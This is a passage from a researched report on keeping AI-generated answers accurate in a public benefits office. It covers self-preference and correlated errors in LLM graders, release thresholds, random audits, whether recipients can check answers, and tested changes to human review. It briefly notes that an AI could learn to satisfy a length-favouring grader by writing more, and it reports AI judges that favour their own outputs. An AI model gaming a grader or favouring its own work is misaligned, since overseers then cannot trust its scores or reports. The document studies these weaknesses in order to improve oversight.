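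A model may also favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this using criteria that software can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test. Some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if the output was their own. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts on code were right. GPT-5 may have made these errors in its code because it could not recognise them as errors. On simple writing instructions, most of the differences could have been due to chance.

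Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Showing the models' names reduced the average effect by only about 0.09 places, so the main cause is not name recognition but could be familiar style or reasoning.

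A grader releases an answer if its score is high enough, whatever its rank, and self-preference was much less uniform in the scores than in the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own 0.67 points higher. Some of this reflects how strict each model is in general. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the models' verdicts with those of physicians, so it is unclear which judges were right. Answers twice as long also ranked about 1.3 places better, so an AI that learned to satisfy such a grader might just write more.

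### When different models make the same mistake

Using a second company's model as the grader avoids some of this bias, but the two models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance among three wrong options. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers that both models gave were marked correct.

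Tan, Sun and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that a larger model from the Llama family kept repeating the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where a model from the Qwen family kept repeating one. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the Qwen model repeated an error, including those the Llama model got right. A second model can catch many errors because it knows the right answer, but when it doesn't, it is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

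The overlap also limits what an office gains by adding graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two *decision models*, cheap systems that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with language models that judged the same essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

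Many of these errors are open to dispute. In work rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. Letting a decision model settle the clear cases and sending the rest to one of the suppliers' cheaper language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. This usually saved money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

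Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models from different families, deciding by majority vote, also reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A grader from another family is still a sensible choice for the benefits office.

### Setting the threshold for release

Most graders produce a score, and the office decides how good it must be. Mulakkayala and colleagues show what this choice involves. They used a language model to estimate the chance that the source supported each statement in the answers their detector had flagged, then compared different thresholds with the human labels:

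| Flag a statement if its estimated chance of support is below | Unsupported statements caught | Supported statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 19% |
| 50% | 86% | 27% |
| 90% | 91% | 39% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest caught another 12 of every 100 unsupported statements but wrongly flagged another 20 of every 100 supported ones. The test had nearly five supported statements for every unsupported one, so each extra unsupported statement caught came with almost eight extra false alarms.

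Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. With the costs assumed earlier for claims, the office should hold any answer with more than about a 5.9% chance of being wrong. It could set a stricter threshold for questions about entitlement, because a wrong answer about savings could lead to someone losing their housing support, while one about opening hours only wastes a journey.

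A threshold set for one grader doesn't carry over to another. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge the same 916 answers after an AI had rewritten the suspect statements. One model still flagged unsupported content in 65% of the answers, and another flagged it in 98%.

Rewriting an answer is an alternative to holding it back. The researchers also tried deleting suspect statements or replacing them with text from the source. All three judges found that deletion removed the most unsupported content, but it kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. The repair step also changed 83.5% of the answers that the detector had flagged but human annotators had found nothing wrong with. One replacement swapped a description of a restaurant's atmosphere for a sentence about its menu. In an answer about benefits, deleting a doubtful exception could make a rule look absolute,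 so automatic repairs would also need checking.

Some questions should go to a person however highly the system scores its answer. *AI Collaboration Modes* recommends transferring those outside the system's agreed scope and stopping the system after a set number of consecutive errors. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) evaluated an AI that questions customers and routes their cases. Over 90% of its transfers to a person were correct, but it missed up to 10% of the cases that needed one.

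### Held cases, complaints and audits

Employees at the benefits office would see the 1,020 held questions, but would learn nothing from them about the 240 errors among the released answers. They would learn of some of these errors through complaints, but rarely of those that wrongly discouraged people from claiming benefits.

To find the rest, the office has to check a random sample of released answers. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, recommends something similar for medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test medical AI on the assumption that clinicians will do little to correct it. He also wants experts to check random samples once it is in use.

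Suppose auditors check 300 released answers and find no errors. If 1% of all released answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of answers checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Checking 300 answers at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

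With the grader assumed here, the auditors would more likely find about eight errors, for an estimated error rate of 2.7% (95% confidence interval about 1.4% to 5.2%). Combining this estimate with a careful count of the errors among the held answers also gives a rough catch rate for the grader. If 560 held answers were wrong and between 122 and 464 wrong answers were released, the grader caught between 55% and 82% of the errors. The grader needs to catch 64% to match a full review by employees, and the lower figure is below that, so the office would need a larger sample to be sure that the grader was good enough.

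All of this assumes the auditors miss nothing. When Yu and colleagues re-examined the RAGTruth answers, they found about 1.7 times as many faulty cases as the original annotators had marked. They also cite a separate check of 408 answers, in which the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Stricter standards may explain some of the difference, but people looking for errors had clearly overlooked many. If the office's auditors notice only 60% of wrong answers, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

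Real audits can be much smaller. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) investigated an AI that summarises asylum cases for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. At that rate, the benefits office would check 27 of its released answers a month. If all 27 were correct, the office could conclude only that the error rate is below about 10.5%.

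The Home Office found higher error rates in its sampled checks than in its pilot, so an organisation should not rely on pilot results once a system is in use. A pilot can also make the new system look better than it is if the pilot cases differ from those the system handles later. Wu, Li and Qiu (2026) avoided this in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* by reviewing samples of real conversations after a customer-service chatbot was launched. They rated 89.5% of the chatbot's sample as accurate, compared with 79.0% of an equally large sample from the older system. The benefits office would have to repeat its audit whenever it changed the model, the grader or the rules that the answers describe.

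## Whether people who receive an answer can check it

An audit finds errors only after people have acted on them. At the benefits office, 240 wrong answers a month get past the grader, and then only the claimant can catch the error before it does harm. Suppose a woman reads on the office's website that her savings rule out housing support, when they don't. To catch the mistake, she must know enough to suspect the answer, have somewhere to look up the rule, and think it worth the time to check.

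In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies on chatbots that give information on an organisation's behalf, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw a similar distinction between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so it is often unclear at which step people went wrong.

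It can be reasonable not to check an answer. If 2.7% of the office's released answers are wrong, a claimant would have to check about 37, on average, to find one error. At five minutes each, that would take about three hours. It makes sense to spend five minutes on an answer that decides whether she can pay her rent, but probably not on every answer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell which of a language model's answers to doubt. They showed 301 people answers from three models, most with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also extracted each model's internal estimate of that probability, which readers did not see.

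The models' internal estimates separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were right. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. The researchers varied the length at random. For GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, for example, the median lengths were 115, 34 and nine words.

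On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. These were hard questions on subjects most participants did not know, and the models are now old. But a claimant asking about a benefit for the first time also knows little about the subject, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

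### Answers that express uncertainty

A model could tell readers when it is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence closely followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal estimate, readers were better at judging the answers' accuracy, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

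In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers and an AI response. The responses were wrong half the time, and participants could check them by opening the links they contained or searching the web. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as a score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least sure of.

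| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. People checked less when they were shown scores for each step. They opened links an average of 0.32 times per question, down from 0.56, and searched the web 0.25 times, down from 0.34. One participant in that group saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. Language models often give their wrong answers scores that are too high, so more accurate scores might have helped more.

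The participants were right more often than the AI, which was right only half the time. But without an uncertainty display, they rejected 17% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. By the formula used earlier for reviewers, people who reject answers at these rates do better than the AI only if it is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Claimants who did the same would believe something wrong about 18% of the time, although only 2.7% of the answers they received were wrong. The real figure should be lower, because claimants would probably trust a more accurate service more.

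The wording used to express uncertainty may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### What got lost between the chatbot and the patient

People may also get a worse answer than the system could have given, because they don't know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would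 at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a human in between:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

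The first drop happened largely because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the participant never added more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot. People with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

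Participants could not notice some errors from their own conversation alone. Two participants, who could not see each other's answers, sent the model very similar descriptions of a type of brain haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may do more to draw out missing information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several leading models did better than a control group on seven of eight sets of biology problems. They still often did worse than the models alone, so better models can make people more accurate without closing the gap Bean and colleagues found. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many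 patients' questions about breathing problems well, but all three still made major safety errors, particularly in urgent cases.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People can research an answer at length and still miss the error, so lack of time is not the whole explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to judge long answers by GPT-4 to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right; it was right on 75% of the questions. They gave their own estimate, read the AI's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

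Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Another ten people, who researched the questions without any AI, averaged 73%. Their skill at research varied a great deal. Two of them did better than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of those people.

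After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency of people to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. Such information is easy to find for a long answer because most of its statements may be true. If the woman with savings confirms that the form has the right name and that a savings limit exists, she may become more confident in the answer without checking whether her kind of savings counts towards the limit.

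The list of points to investigate might have prevented this, but experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who earned a bonus for right answers and had different instructions.

In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people could question the model, GPT-3.5, but had no outside sources. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

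The researchers also examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model produced arguments for the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Asking the same thing in different ways is therefore a useful check for someone with no other source, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

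### Links that few people open

Many AI services cite sources so that people can check an answer more easily. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

A link helps only people who open it or notice that it looks wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The chatbot always gave links, and a button beside it opened a web search. Only 1% of the pages without AI content that people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. This figure is a share of pages, so it does not show how many answers people checked, but those who did check mostly found their own sources.

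People's attitude to chatbots affected whether they checked an answer more than the answer itself did. Some people checked every time and others never did, so neither group focused on the answers most likely to be wrong. A friendly tone also made people agree with wrong answers more often.

People opened links far more often in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where the questions were medical and the verification tools were prominent. Participants in both experiments were paid to answer questions. Someone at home may not have that reason to check, but may have much more at stake.

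Even someone who opens the link cannot be sure the answer is right, because sources change. In one question, Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname during the experiment, but it became Guyana soon afterwards, when the underlying sources changed. A benefits page can also go out of date when a savings limit changes in April.

A source can also be accurate and current without supporting the claim. Another question asked which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. None had, but there were pages about investments made by other kinds of company, or in other years. A reader who saw the right country and a large sum might not notice that the page described a different investment. Some links also don't work, and Yazan and colleagues had to keep regenerating answers until every link did.

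Searching for other sources can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. In the Yazan experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict, so web search may work better for a question that one official page answers plainly.

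### Warnings and the Air Canada ruling

The easiest way to encourage checking is to add a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, for instance, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people spot errors in three kinds of task.

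More detailed warnings can lower trust without making people feel better able to judge. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with fuller descriptions of AI's risks among 500 people. The fuller versions reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they dealt specifically with health. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on it, except for those who knew more about AI, who probably needed the help least. The experiment measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone caught a wrong answer.

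A warning or a link may not move responsibility for an answer to the user. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility in a similar way and lost. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page stating that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt did not open it, and the airline later refused the refund.

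A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in the passenger's favour. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that the airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal rejected. The tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) gives the damages as C$650.88.

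According to the legal magazine Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that a customer cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. The magazine points out that this was not a court decision. Other tribunals may decide differently, especially if a service states its limits more clearly. Still, the reasoning fits the evidence on links. Moffatt had a link to the correct rule but, like most people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, did not use it.

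### What the person asking knows best

Knowing their own circumstances gives recipients one advantage over any grader or employee. If the benefits office's chatbot explains the savings limit for couples, a woman who lives alone can see that the answer does not apply to her. An auditor who sees only her question and the rules might consider the answer correct.

In one conversation in the Oxford trial, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, errors that anyone in Britain could recognise without medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues also saw participants redirect a conversation after a model had made a mistake. One participant apparently held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. The participants were acting out scenarios. Real patients know far more about their own symptoms and history,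 so they might notice more mistakes.

But people don't always know which of their circumstances matter. The woman who lives alone will notice an answer about couples, but she may not realise that money she holds for her son could be treated differently from her own savings. If she doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't ask, the answer will seem to fit her. The office could make such gaps easier to notice by stating in each answer whom it applies to and what it assumes about their savings. She could then check those details against her own life without having to know the benefit rules.

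## Changes to the review step that have been tested

Claimants can compare an answer only with what they know about themselves, but the office can redesign the checks its own employees make. Most proposed changes aim to make reviewers more critical of the AI. This can backfire, because more critical reviewers may also reject more correct outputs. Suppose a change raises the catch rate by Δ*c* and the false override rate by Δ*f*. By the earlier formula, it reduces errors only if:

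*e* × Δ*c* > (1 − *e*) × Δ*f*

The benefits office's AI makes 11.5 correct proposals for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to rise by more than 11.5 points for each point added to the false override rate.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing, which in the heart-sound trial meant answering before seeing the AI's advice, can take other forms. Doctors already used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

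| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

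If forcing adds 19 percentage points to the catch rate and five to the false override rate, it reduces total errors only where the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. Caseworkers who reacted the same way would correct another 152 of the AI's 800 errors but wrongly override another 460 correct proposals. The office could instead use forcing only on the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores, where the AI is wrong 42% of the time. Caseworkers would then correct about 80 more errors and introduce about 29. A 30-second wait would take up 83 hours a month if applied to all claims, but only about eight if applied to these.

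Later tests of forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Answering first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial either. The task may explain some of the difference, because people could find the right ingredient by looking again at a photo of a meal, but rereading a patient's file may not reveal whether the patient will become violent. Some of the heart-sound physicians abandoned a correct first answer, so people also need enough confidence in their first judgement to keep it.

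People also tend to dislike designs that force them to think. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from these designs on the full task, which included choosing the substitute. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such designs better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand more thought.

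### Whether the AI or the reviewer goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders for consulting an AI among 70 US physicians. The physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 the researchers had set up for collaboration. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI along with the case, and could revise them after reading its reply.

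Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, scores were 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

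These results don't show that seeing the AI's answer first helps people catch its errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so following it closely was a good strategy. This is the trial mentioned earlier, in which the AI often repeated the physicians' diagnoses when it went second.

Software can avoid that problem by having the AI analyse the case separately and hiding the result until the reviewer has answered. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a tool for assessing documents that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before seeing the AI's, then shows the two side by side. They demonstrated the tool on a research paper but did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

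Answering first also reveals when the AI makes people's answers worse, which nobody can tell if the AI goes first. After consulting the AI, physicians in the second group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

### Traffic lights and warnings

A *nudge* changes how people see a choice without removing any of the options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one on 72 physicians trained in using AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a confidence rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95%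 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, published on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. The light therefore gives physicians new information, much as a colleague's opinion would, besides reminding them to be careful. This may explain why it helped even though displaying an AI's own confidence often has not.

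The gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the three models were judging mistakes they had not made, and models tend to be worse at recognising their own. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed recommendations, scores on those rose by about 15 points. If the light also made physicians doubt some good advice, scores rose by more than that on the flawed recommendations but fell on the others.

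A written warning takes less effort to add, but its protection is limited. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled every sample and was always wrong about one kind. The first of three experiments had 175 students. In the later part of the AI-assisted phase, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors on that kind of sample than those who had read nothing about its accuracy. Students who had read that 80% were correct did not differ reliably from either group.

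Even without a warning, students estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong had not stopped them from following its wrong recommendations. In the third experiment, people who received a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI. General warnings about chatbots have had even weaker effects, perhaps because chatbot users can't check an answer just by looking more closely, as these participants could.

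### Explanations and the case on both sides

Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task, according to *AI Watchdog*. The law students' linked quotations mostly met that condition.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three formats. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans, and all but a control group also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4:

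| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed it when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, the most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80.0% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

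Only the last improvement over no AI is unlikely to be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors, but the evidence is weak. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice.

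The researchers tried to separate these effects. Radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. In cases where GPT-4's accuracy was the same in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis. This comparison may understate the benefit because it excludes cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer. The reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare diagnosis, which adds about half a minute of reading.

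The list of five diagnoses seems to have made wrong advice more persuasive. Radiologists may have assumed that GPT-4 had already weighed the alternatives. But listing possibilities with reasons for each is different from showing the case against the AI's preferred answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a similar criticism of existing forcing designs, which it says explain only the option the machine chose and give no useful information about the others.

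The benefits office could show caseworkers the documents that support paying a claim and the documents that support refusing it. This would suit scored recommendations with two possible outcomes, but evidence that it works is thin. In the earlier study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy overall. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues could also see evidence for and against each diagnosis, but this was only one part of a larger system. Presenting two equally persuasive cases could also cause false overrides, since the AI's proposal is correct on 92% of claims.

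*AI Watchdog* cites a study that tested hiding part of the AI's solution to make people think. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. It also cites work on data analysis in which people found it easier to check and steer an AI when it split the task into steps and assumptions they could edit. That approach would suit the analyst who works with an agent, because she would see choices she might otherwise miss.

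### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting marks the words or sentences where the AI's confidence is lowest, so that the employee can check those first. It could help most with drafts, since an employee reading a 300-word letter doesn't otherwise know which statements might be wrong. But in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

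Highlighting possible errors may lead people to read the unmarked text less carefully. Take a hypothetical office where employees normally catch 30% of errors in letters. With highlighting, they catch 80% of errors in marked passages but only 20% elsewhere. If the software marks 70% of the errors, they catch 62% overall. If it marks only 10%, they catch 26%, fewer than without highlighting. An office should therefore measure how many errors its software marks before showing the marks to employees. Highlighting also can't mark a missing paragraph, so a list of what every letter must contain would be a better safeguard against omissions.

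### Practice on known errors

Training could show employees known mistakes by the AI so that they learn what such mistakes look like. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less afterwards, but they also warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. To avoid this effect in their experiments, they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples.

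General training about AI seems to be insufficient, as it did not protect the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* from flawed recommendations. The nudge improved results even for physicians who had completed at least ten hours of training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which intervening while doctors were making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases in advance.

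Regular practice with feedback has better support. In the search experiments described earlier, it helped people find rare targets, but not kinds of target that were never included in the practice. The office should therefore have employees practise on many kinds of error, mixed with correct letters. An 80-minute course like the law students' would take a team of ten about 13 hours in total, far less time than a 30-second wait on every claim would add.

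### Fewer cases per hour

A limit on cases per hour gives reviewers time to check and removes the reward for rushing. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

More time doesn't help much if reviewers don't know how to use it. Graders in workshops run by Faas and colleagues had 20 minutes to check 82 marked answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They preferred to use the AI's known strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to focus on borderline cases, rather than check every answer.

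The office's caseworkers handle six claims an hour at ten minutes each. A limit of four an hour would add 833 hours a month. If a wrong decision does damage equivalent to ten hours of work, the extra time would have to prevent at least 83 errors a month to be worthwhile. If false overrides stayed the same, the catch rate would have to rise from 60% to just over 70%. The office could instead review only the 3,000 claims in the lower two confidence bands and allow 15 minutes for each. That would take 750 hours, less than half the 1,667 that a full review takes now.

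### Written reasons and laborious corrections

Some organisations might require a written reason for overriding the AI, so that reviewers think carefully and managers can learn from the overrides. But if only overrides need a reason, accepting the AI's proposal becomes easier than rejecting it. Beck and colleagues tested a similar burden on 2,784 people who checked an AI's readings of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Having to correct the errors they flagged made people more likely to accept wrong readings.

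Reviewers reported fewer errors when they also had to correct them. The researchers had expected this, because survey respondents often learn to give answers that spare them a follow-up question. An office that introduces a long correction form could therefore see fewer reported errors even though the AI makes as many as before. It would be safer to let an employee flag a letter with one click and have someone else correct it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

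Requiring caseworkers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation, as well as for overriding one, would make the effort of the two choices more equal. At one minute per claim, this would take them 167 hours a month. It would not prove that they had thought independently, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments. Asking them which document settles the claim might work better if the AI hasn't already named one, but this needs testing.

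### Catching errors or just feeling surer

The changes differ in what they do to wrong and correct outputs:

| Change | Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | More errors caught in one experiment, no improvement in two others | Probably more false overrides | Recommendations with low scores |
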